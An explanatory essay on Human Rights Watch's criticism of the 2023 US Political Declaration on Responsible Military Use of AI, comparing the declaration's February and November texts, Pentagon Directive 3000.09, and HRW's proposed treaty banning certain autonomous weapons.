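# Human Rights Watch's Critique of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

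## What the United States proposed in 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page set of non-binding guidelines for armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI). The US State Department published a first version on 16 February 2023 and a revised one in November 2023, when other governments began to endorse it. On the day the declaration first appeared, Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international non-governmental organisation that investigates human rights abuses, called it "flawed" in a statement reported by Gizmodo. HRW urged the United States to help negotiate a treaty instead. It had campaigned for one since 2012, when it co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations.

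### Weapons, decision support and the law of war

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One kind is the loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until its sensors find something that fits a target description, then dives into it. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch names Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet among the autonomous weapons that use AI in their critical functions.

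A decision-support system sifts data and suggests targets or courses of action, and an officer formally decides. HRW's examples include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which classify people and objects, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used to identify priority targets in their 2026 campaign against Iran. In practice, such systems can be hard to distinguish from autonomous weapons. HRW warns of "de facto" automation because an officer who has seconds to approve a suggestion, and cannot see how the software arrived at it, exercises little judgment. The treaty that HRW wants would cover only autonomous weapons, while the Political Declaration also covers decision support and other military uses of AI.

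International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whichever system the attacker uses. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and aim only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to verify the target and limit incidental harm (precautions). These duties fall on people. Whether harm would be "excessive" depends on the particular place and moment, and Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can judge this without being able to foresee how the weapon will behave there.

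The US government does not dispute these rules, and both versions of the declaration refer to them. The disagreement is over whether the rules are enough for weapons that select targets by themselves or states need to write new law.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty

*Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis 2020), a report for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, divides agreements between states into those governed by law and "political commitments", which rest only on international politics or morality. The Political Declaration is a political commitment.

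To join a treaty, a government signs it and then usually has to ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, but it can endorse a declaration just by announcing that it does. The US president can do this without approval from Congress, as the U.S. government explained in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*. Treaty drafters write that parties "shall" do something. US drafters avoid that word, along with "agree" and "entry into force", in non-binding texts so that nobody mistakes them for treaties.

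A state that breaks a treaty rule violates international law. It must end the violation and make reparation to the other parties for the damage, and they can take it to an international court if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. If a state ignores a declaration it has endorsed, it breaks a political promise, and the other endorsing states can protest or stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service notes in *International Law and Agreements* that non-binding instruments "may still carry significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Few arms treaties give a court automatic jurisdiction, so in practice the remedies for breaking a treaty and ignoring a declaration differ less than the duties do.

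### From a code of conduct to a declaration

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. On 2 December 2021 a US official, Josh Dorosin, told a CCW meeting in Geneva that the best way to make progress was "a non-binding code of conduct", as AFP reported in *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The United States wanted CCW members to spend the next two years considering such a code.

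According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the idea "received little support" at the CCW's review conference later that month. HRW was not a neutral observer, since it opposed the proposal, but the outcome fits its account. The conference took up neither the code nor the treaty negotiations that many members wanted, and agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022. HRW counted 40 countries that had called for new law by then. By February 2023 the number was over 80, according to Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023).

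The declaration revived the voluntary approach outside the CCW, so it needs only the states that choose to endorse it. A CCW code would have needed every member's consent. The declaration is also much broader in scope. In written answers to a trade publication, *State Department response to Breaking Defense*, the U.S. State Department (2023) called it "complementary to, but independent of" the CCW talks and stressed that it concerned military AI broadly, including weapons. The department also repeated that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. A week after the declaration's launch, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on such a treaty.

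### The launch, and the other document from The Hague

Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the declaration at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea organised the summit, which took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Jenkins said that the declaration "can be a focal point for international cooperation" (Corder, 2023, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*). She called the US approach to military AI "responsible speed", meaning that those pursuing its benefits also had to act safely and lawfully. The declaration largely reflects this approach, as it sets conditions for adopting military AI and doesn't ban any weapon.

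Governments at the summit also issued a "call to action" at the same closing session. This was the summit's own document, separate from the US declaration. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy counted 57 endorsing states in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), while news reports at the time said 60 or more. China endorsed the call but is not on the list of states that endorsed the US declaration that November. The organisers had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the call, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

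The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) also differs in content. In most of its 25 points, the participants recognise a problem or invite someone to study it. It is open to companies, universities and campaign groups as well as states. The participants undertake to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions" and stress human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacity. They do not set out how a military should test a system or who should approve it. The word "weapon" does not appear in the text. The omission was at least partly deliberate. In its call for proposals the previous September, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) had already left lethal autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora".

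Stop Killer Robots complained that because both texts came out at the closing ceremony, participants had no chance to engage with either.

### What states should do and what they will do

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a copy of the November text as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It contains ten measures, lettered A to J. The best guide to what the drafters meant is a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, took part in the drafting, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. Steene and Jenks point out that "military AI capabilities", the term used throughout the text, covers more than weapons, including decision support,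 intelligence analysis and even payroll.

Measure A is a general call for states to make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI consistently with their existing legal obligations. A legal review checks, before a weapon enters service, whether forces can use it lawfully. Legal reviews are only one example, and Steene and Jenks mention training and the reporting of violations as other steps that would count.

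Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks note that the measure does not cover the use of these systems, which they place under the measures on law, care and training. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a senior-level review before formal development and again before fielding, and they treat this review as the model for measure C.

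States should also take steps to minimise "unintended bias" (D). The provision is limited to unintended bias because some bias is intentional. A military short of air defence officers, for instance, might build software that favours them for promotion. Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" (E), and developers should use methods, data and documentation that the state's own defence personnel can understand and audit (F). Steene and Jenks state explicitly that (F) gives nobody outside a state's defence establishment a right to inspect them.

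Training (G) should teach the people who use or approve a system enough about its limits to make "context-informed judgments" about it. It should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" (H) and undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" within those uses throughout its life (I). If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded.

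Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". According to Steene and Jenks, the more serious the possible failure, the more stringent the safeguard should be. The declaration gives no scale for this. Six of its ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what the word means for its own forces.

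After the measures comes a list of things that endorsing states "will" do:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures' implementation, and refine them or add new ones;
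- promote the measures to other countries, "without prejudice" to discussions in other forums.

The second item comes closest to accountability. It calls for self-reporting, but the declaration sets up no body to collect or check the reports.

### How the text changed between February and November

The February draft had twelve "best practices", which Inside Unmanned Systems listed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The drafters later cut the list to ten by deleting the practice on nuclear weapons and moving the one on continued discussions into the list of things states "will" do. They also reworded most of the remaining practices.

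| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No provision |
| Human judgment | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Law | "effective steps" to ensure only lawful use | "appropriate steps" to ensure lawful use; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
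| Senior oversight | "all" high-consequence capabilities | High-consequence capabilities, without "all" |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles | Adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Training | Understand the system's capabilities and limits | The same, plus the risk of automation bias |
| Deactivation | States should design the ability into their systems | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
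| Exports | A subject for continued discussions | No provision |

The nuclear practice was the most concrete of the twelve. According to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the commitment in a 2022 working paper. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst who attended the summit, told Corder that nuclear weapons were "easily the highest risk" in this field and thought it important that Washington had included them. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks do not discuss the deletion, and the U.S. State Department's November statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), gives no reason for it.

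The commitment has continued outside the declaration. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress has endorsed a version of the principle in a defence law, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Endorsing the declaration does not commit a state to that principle.

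"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the Pentagon's standard for human involvement in the use of force, and it sets no fixed minimum. Without the phrase, none of the ten measures mentions human judgment or human control by name. Two weaker references remain from the February draft: the opening paragraph's "responsible human chain of command and control" and the "context-informed judgments" that training should make possible. Apart from the nuclear practice, the deleted phrase was the only wording in the draft that made human judgment a requirement in its own right, although one could argue that little was lost because the phrase was so flexible.

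Under the February text, states were to "design and engineer" their systems so that someone could switch them off, but by November this had become one safeguard a state might choose. The State Department's summary of the declaration, which describes high-consequence systems as "capable of being deactivated", is closer to the February text, although Steene and Jenks still quoted the summary in November.

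The November revision added a warning about automation bias and a sentence on protecting civilians. Its opening also refers to international law as a whole, where the draft had mentioned only humanitarian law. On balance, though, the revised text is less demanding on the point that matters most to HRW, the human role in the use of force. HRW's critique dates from February 2023 and addresses the draft's twelve practices, not the ten measures that governments endorsed in November.

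## What Human Rights Watch objected to

HRW's direct comments on the Political Declaration are brief and date from February and March 2023. On the day of the launch, Mary Wareham, HRW's arms advocacy director, posted two messages on Twitter, which Gizmodo reproduced. In one, she dismissed "flawed political declarations that pave the way for a future of automated killing". In the other, she complained that the United States was presenting the declaration as an interim step after opposing new law for a decade. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023), a Reuters report, says that HRW also challenged the United States to define "appropriate".

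Two longer texts followed in March. Wareham spoke at a CCW meeting on 6 March (Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* (2023)), and she and Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at HRW, wrote *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* for Just Security. The two share much of their wording, and both criticise the US declaration and the Dutch call to action.

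Human Rights Watch objected that the declaration does not create law, prohibit any weapon or define the human role. It also objected that the declaration accepts further development of autonomous weapons, which could encourage investment in them, and lets governments that oppose a treaty appear to be taking action.

### It creates no law

Docherty and Wareham argue that humanitarian and human rights law "were written for humans and not machines" and badly need an update. If they are right, a text that leaves the law unchanged cannot solve the problem. Steene and Jenks write that the declaration neither adds to states' legal obligations nor alters them, so the objection applies to the November text as much as to the February draft.

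The dispute is over whether new law is needed, and when. In its written answers of March 2023, the U.S. State Department argued that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation was "likely to fail". It wanted states to clarify first what humanitarian law requires of autonomous weapons, and said treaty supporters should welcome this because a treaty would need the same work. The argument is reasonable, but the department made it for a proposal that the United States and several allies had submitted under the CCW. It suits the declaration less well, which states that countries should comply with humanitarian law but doesn't clarify what any of that law's rules require.

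Wareham's complaint about the "interim step" also has some support. Steene and Jenks call the declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step", but the next steps they describe are meetings at which endorsing states share good practice and lessons learned. Neither version of the declaration commits anyone to work towards a treaty.

Other critics focused on enforcement. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, asked Sterling, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a US non-governmental organisation, said in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state could endorse the principles and then violate them "with impunity". This slightly overstates the problem, because a state that uses an AI-guided weapon to attack civilians violates humanitarian law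 whether or not it has endorsed the declaration. Klare's point holds for what the declaration adds to the law, such as senior oversight or training against automation bias.

### It forbids no weapon

HRW wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people. The declaration bans neither. The twelve practices in the draft and the ten measures in the November text all concern how states should develop and use military AI.

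The best reply is that the declaration covers far more than weapons, so its measures have to suit payroll software as well as loitering munitions. The United States was also discussing weapon bans elsewhere. In May 2023, it joined six other states in submitting draft articles to the CCW. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* notes that these articles covered prohibited weapons. But the sponsors meant them to clarify existing law, so the articles would mostly restate limits that already bind states. HRW's proposed ban on weapons that target people would go further.

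The declaration's history also weakens the argument based on its scope. The February draft covered military AI just as broadly, yet it asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, so a general text can evidently set a specific limit on one class of weapon. The drafters included no such limit for autonomous weapons, and by November they had removed the one for nuclear weapons.

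### It does not define the human role

The February draft asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. HRW's challenge to define "appropriate" was brief, but it had set out its reasons days earlier in a review of the directive, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The review shows what the phrase has meant in US internal policy, but not how other endorsing states would read it.

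The Department of Defense's revised *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch objects that neither this version nor the 2012 original makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The US says the vagueness is deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 US statement that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is plausible, since a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a building to strike may have days. The article adds that "meaningful human control", the standard HRW prefers, is just as ambiguous. The wording may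 be, but HRW would use its standard to set a minimum and would ban weapons that cannot meet it. Without a minimum, it is hard to tell when a state has fallen short. The US phrase still had no agreed definition in July 2026, by which time the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

HRW was also concerned that high-level officials can waive the directive's senior-level review "in cases of urgent military need". According to Breaking Defense (2023), the waiver can cover most aspects of the review, though not all. HRW asked the Pentagon to limit waivers and to be open about its reviews. Congress has since met part of that request, though the public may still not learn of waivers. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, summarises an act that requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of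 any waiver, giving the reasons, describing the weapon and stating how long the waiver will last.

HRW raised several of its concerns at a Pentagon briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023, where an official spoke on condition of anonymity.

| Subject | HRW's concern | The official's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" became "will" | "Shall" indicates a legal obligation | Not "an intentional change"; it followed the department's style guide |
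| Deleted references to "control" | "Control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to direct a weapon | The word had raised questions about how it differs from "judgment", and it was "cleaner" to remove it |
| New definition of "unintended engagement" | It may exclude unintended harm from a strike on an intended target | The aim was to broaden the definition |
| Senior reviews | Nobody outside the department knows whether any weapon has gone through one | He could not comment "on individual weapons systems" |

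The answer on "shall" checks out, since the style guide tells writers not to use the word, as HRW itself notes.

HRW's evidence on "control" is weaker than it first looks. The deletion it quotes removed a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase concerns an enemy or hacker taking over the weapon, and has little to do with a commander's control over what the weapon attacks. But the official did not defend the change on those grounds. He linked it to the argument over "control" and "judgment", which supports HRW's view that the Pentagon was avoiding a word US diplomats had repeatedly objected to.

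HRW also has the more natural reading of "unintended engagement". The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. If a weapon hits its intended target, a tank, and also destroys the house next to it, the old definition covers the damage to the house but the new one may not.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had "been required to undergo" a review. The Congressional Research Service found the same year that no weapon was known to have undergone one, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. HRW quotes that explanation only in a footnote. According to Breaking Defense, the spokesperson's statement could mean either that no weapon had the features that trigger a review or that the Pentagon had waived the review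 for any that did.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, suggests a third explanation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met eleven additional requirements, and perhaps nobody in the department had been willing to seek certification. HRW therefore shows that the public had no evidence of the safeguard in use, but not that the Pentagon evaded it.

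The review also gives the Pentagon some credit. The revised directive requires designers to keep a weapon's attacks within a geographic area and other limits that fit the commander's intentions. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets can trigger a new review of the weapon.

By November the drafters had deleted "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the declaration, so HRW's original question no longer applies to its wording. But the underlying objection has become stronger, because the new text calls only for "appropriate care". Steene and Jenks write that this would "of course include adherence to the law of armed conflict", but they do not say how much a person must understand or decide before a weapon fires.

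### It accepts autonomous weapons and may encourage them

Docherty and Wareham write that the US and Dutch texts accept "continued development and acquisition" of autonomous weapons as long as states comply with existing law, processes and ethical principles. This is correct, and the US government would be unlikely to deny it. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote lists preserving states' "ability to responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain" as one of the declaration's goals.

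Docherty and Wareham add that the two initiatives "could facilitate even greater investments in these weapons". Wareham made the same prediction in her speech to the CCW, where she said "we fear" that this would happen, but neither text explains how the initiatives would increase investment.

In February, HRW and the International Human Rights Clinic had said much the same about Directive 3000.09, but that review explained how it might happen. Citing an email from Klare, it suggested that more specific procedures might speed up development, presumably because weapons developers would know what they had to do to get approval. The declaration contains no such procedures. It might still encourage investment by making autonomous weapons look legitimate, but HRW would have to argue that separately. By contrast, the CSIS explanation for the missing reviews implies that demanding rules can put developers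 off.

Investment has continued. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was setting up the command in late 2026, but nothing connects it to the declaration. HRW had named ten countries, including China, Iran and Russia, that were investing heavily before the declaration appeared.

HRW complained in its review that Directive 3000.09 did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons, because it allows sales abroad that pass the existing checks. This concern has become more relevant because the declaration's February draft listed exports for discussion, but the November text dropped them.

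### It lets opponents of a treaty appear to act

Docherty and Wareham argue that voluntary measures may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as if they are "doing something". The United States opposed new law. It had proposed a code of conduct in 2021 instead of a treaty, and two weeks after launching the declaration it repeated that treaty talks should wait. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association also traced the declaration to the CCW talks, where many states had called for a binding ban. This evidence doesn't establish US officials' motives, and they may have thought that voluntary rules would work better.

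The declaration's defenders can point to its last commitment. In the U.S. State Department's November text, endorsing states promise to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". A government can therefore both endorse the declaration and campaign for a treaty, as Austria has done. Austria and other states had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and in March 2024 the endorsing states chose Austria as one of five countries to chair their working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

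Austria's example shows that endorsing the declaration doesn't mean a state opposes a treaty. This doesn't refute HRW's claim, which was about governments that already oppose new law. Such a government could still cite the declaration as a reason to delay, despite the "without prejudice" clause. But no state had endorsed the declaration when HRW objected, so HRW could not yet point to one that was using it this way. HRW also had no example yet to support its broader claim that voluntary measures "only pave the way for a more uncertain and dangerous future", which Wareham introduced to the CCW with the words "in our view".

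### Harsher and milder critics

Stop Killer Robots was harsher than HRW, calling the declaration "feeble" and its commitments "among the weakest of proposals made by any State" in the UN talks. It compared the text to Russia's proposal, which also offered no new rules. Ousman Noor, who worked for the coalition, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" (Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon's directive 'the most backwards position'*). The coalition was also more specific than HRW about what was missing. The declaration set no limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area or with how much force, and did not require that people be able to predict and explain what the weapon does.

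Human Rights Watch used "backwards" to compare the declaration with the earlier US position. In their joint CCW proposal, the United States and five allies had accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and the declaration did neither. But the declaration did not replace the proposal, which would have made it a retreat. The State Department said in March 2023 that it would keep promoting the proposal, and the draft articles of May, which had a section on prohibited weapons, show that it did.

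The Arms Control Association was milder than the other two groups, calling the declaration "constructive but inadequate". Klare described the principles as "comprehensive and commendable" even though states could not readily enforce them. The association also wanted treaty negotiations, but it disagreed with the other groups about whether the declaration does harm. It saw the declaration as a positive signal that did too little, whereas Noor called it an attempt to undermine the effort to reach a treaty. HRW was closer to Noor, saying that such declarations "pave the way" for automated killing. The association's verdict was the easiest to defend in 2023, because the declaration's inadequacy was evident from its text, while the harm was still a forecast.

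### The 2026 briefing on decision support

HRW returned to the declaration in a June 2026 briefing for UN talks on military AI in Geneva. It credited the declaration and similar texts, including those from the REAIM summits, with having "raised awareness and surfaced areas of shared concern". But it argued that they are limited to "high-level and abstract language of 'responsibility'", which risks erasing states' existing obligations and obscuring where states need new rules.

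HRW did not raise the first of those two risks in 2023, when it argued mainly that existing law falls short. It now adds that talk of responsibility may also obscure existing law. "Erasing" is too strong a word for the Political Declaration, which repeatedly refers to international humanitarian law and calls for states to comply with it. HRW is more convincing when it says that states need to spell out what compliance requires in practice. For example, the declaration does not address speed, but HRW argues that a military that chooses AI in order to attack faster cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify its targets.

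The briefing calls for an immediate moratorium on the use of any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states meet several conditions. States would have to stop using unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally cope with, and ensure that people make life-and-death decisions in practice as well as formally. The systems would also have to be predictable, explainable and traceable.

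The proposed moratorium concerns decision-support systems. It adds to HRW's 2023 demands, since the briefing expressly excludes autonomous weapons, for which HRW still wants a treaty. The proposal also weakens the argument about scope, because HRW now finds the declaration too vague on decision support as well as on weapons.

HRW does not reject voluntary rules altogether. It recommends a process to develop "common good practices" on testing, legal reviews and auditing, which the declaration already covers. Its central demand, a moratorium, has a gap of the kind HRW criticised in the US text. It does not define "basis", so it is unclear whether the moratorium would stop an officer from using an AI suggestion that they had checked independently.

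## The treaty Human Rights Watch wants instead

HRW wants a treaty on autonomous weapons that combines prohibitions with positive obligations, meaning rules that require states to do something. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a report with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, lists three elements:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control;
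- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- positive obligations to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

HRW repeated the proposal in the 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which Edwards (2026) summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

### Two bans and a duty of control

A weapon inherently lacks meaningful human control if its users, however careful, cannot understand and direct what it attacks. An example would be a drone whose software keeps learning in flight, so that its operators cannot predict what it will target. HRW argues that machines lack the judgment and compassion needed to comply with humanitarian and human rights law. It also expects an accountability gap, because when a machine picks the wrong target, a court may find that nobody intended or foresaw the attack. A ban would avoid this gap by keeping such weapons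 out of service.

The ban on weapons that target people rests more on ethics. HRW argues that handing life-and-death decisions to machines dehumanises violence and threatens human dignity, even if the machine is accurate. HRW also warned in a 2025 report that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and discriminate against vulnerable groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law worldwide, wants this ban too. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, has called the ethical risks "too stark". She also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest. Her ban on unpredictable weapons overlaps with HRW's proposed ban on weapons nobody can control.

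The positive obligations cover weapons that people can control but might not. A commander can confine an anti-tank drone to a stretch of open road for twenty minutes, or leave the same drone over a town for two days. A ban on certain designs would not distinguish between these uses, so HRW also wants rules on use.

### An illustration: a drone that hunts people

For example, an operator could give a loitering drone with a camera and a heat sensor an area to search and a description of enemy fighters. The drone would then dive at anyone who fits the description, with no further human decision. It is unclear whether any army has used a weapon like this. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already seen limited use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm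 any use of autonomous weapons.

| Text | The drone attacks people | The same drone attacks only tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Permitted. The state should take steps to ensure lawful use, put the drone under senior oversight, test it, train its users and have safeguards against failure | Permitted on the same terms |
| Directive 3000.09 | Permitted after a senior-level review, which officials can waive in urgent cases. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Permitted on the same terms |
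| HRW's treaty | Forbidden | Permitted only under meaningful human control, and forbidden if the design makes such control impossible |

Using the drone against civilians would be illegal in every case. If a person had to approve each strike, the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon and HRW's treaty would not cover it.

The texts differ most over the drone that attacks people. They differ less in practice over the anti-tank version, because the Pentagon's directive already requires designers to confine attacks to a geographic area. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, whereas under a treaty the United States would have an obligation to the other parties to keep the limits.

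The line between the two columns is also unclear, because attacking a vehicle such as a tank can kill the people inside. A drone that attacks pickup trucks or motorcycles would in practice be targeting the people on them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", as Edwards puts it, which could cover drones that attack motorcycles. Negotiators would have to decide how far that ban extends.

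### Whether existing law is enough

At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Russia contended that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous technologies, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States also considers a new treaty unnecessary. In a working paper of 4 November that Edwards quotes, it argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, two of the grounds on which the law already bans weapons. HRW again answers that states wrote the law for humans, not machines.

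Russia and the United States have a point about weapons that nobody can control, because the law already forbids an army to use a weapon it cannot direct at a military target. HRW's ban would partly restate that law, but it would still help by settling whether a whole class of weapons is legal, instead of leaving each government to review its own.

Their argument is much weaker for weapons that target people. Enemy fighters are lawful targets, so existing law does not forbid a drone that reliably distinguishes them from civilians and from wounded or surrendering soldiers. Only a new rule would forbid it, and the real disagreement is whether states should want one. At CCW talks in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that they cannot "panic" as humans do, and Cuba replied that panic may be a good thing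 in a human. The US working paper also says that "autonomous functions" have reduced risks to civilians in practice. But such functions could include steering a missile more precisely towards a target that a person chose, so this is not evidence that a machine should choose human targets. Even if the United States could show that letting machines choose them reduces civilian casualties, that would not answer HRW's objection about dignity.

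HRW is also concerned about uses outside war. At the Costa Rica conference in February 2023, Docherty warned about machines that kill in policing and border control. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so Russia's answer does not cover these uses. Human rights law does cover them, and it already restricts lethal force by police more tightly than humanitarian law restricts soldiers. HRW would still have to explain what a treaty should add for these uses. In a 2025 statement, Switzerland agreed that autonomous weapons pose problems beyond armed conflict, but wanted "a broader reflection" on them.

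### Whether "meaningful human control" is clearer

HRW complains that the US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed content. Its own standard would have the same problem if it were only a phrase. The best evidence that it can be more comes from a draft that CCW experts discussed in 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Docherty asked states to keep a paragraph with these components of human control and judgment:

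- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use complies with legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

An inspector could check most of these. For the anti-tank drone, a state would have to show that it had set a time limit and a boundary, and that the software could not change either limit. The list sets no maximum duration or area, so a government could set a limit of two days and fifty square kilometres and still claim to comply. HRW's standard is therefore clearer than the American one about which limits a state must set, but not about how strict they must be.

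In September, HRW asked only for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". It did not insist on the word "meaningful", which suggests that it cares more about the list than about that word.

### The case for leaving the CCW

Under the CCW's consensus rule, one state can block a proposal that all the others support. HRW cites a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as the absence of any objection. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The experts lost two of their five days to the dispute and spent the rest in closed informal sessions.

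*An Agenda for Action* also objects that CCW members share no common purpose and set no deadlines, and that some have tried to silence non-governmental organisations. HRW proposed that states wanting a treaty negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, by majority vote and to a deadline. They could use an independent process, as states did for the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), or go through the UN General Assembly, which began the process that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Docherty and Wareham repeated the proposal in Just Security in March 2023 and pointed out that each of these negotiations had taken 15 months or less.

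The precedents show that such a process can produce a treaty quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the treaty would restrain the countries with the most advanced weapons. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three earlier treaties. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, 15 years after other states agreed to ban them. If these powers also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, they could still build the drone in the illustration.

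HRW acknowledges that states may worry about who would take part. It replies that the earlier treaties succeeded and that the CCW is unlikely to achieve anything. HRW is choosing strong rules for fewer states over weak rules for all of them. This is defensible, but it has a serious drawback if the missing states are the ones with the weapons. The United States prefers the opposite, and warned in a November 2026 paper that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. Non-binding rules would avoid that split only because no country would be bound by them.

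### The Belén Communiqué

Docherty and Wareham instead presented the Belén Communiqué as a model. It was adopted at the Costa Rica conference of 23 and 24 February 2023, the first regional intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states issued it, and a summit of Ibero-American heads of state and government endorsed it in March.

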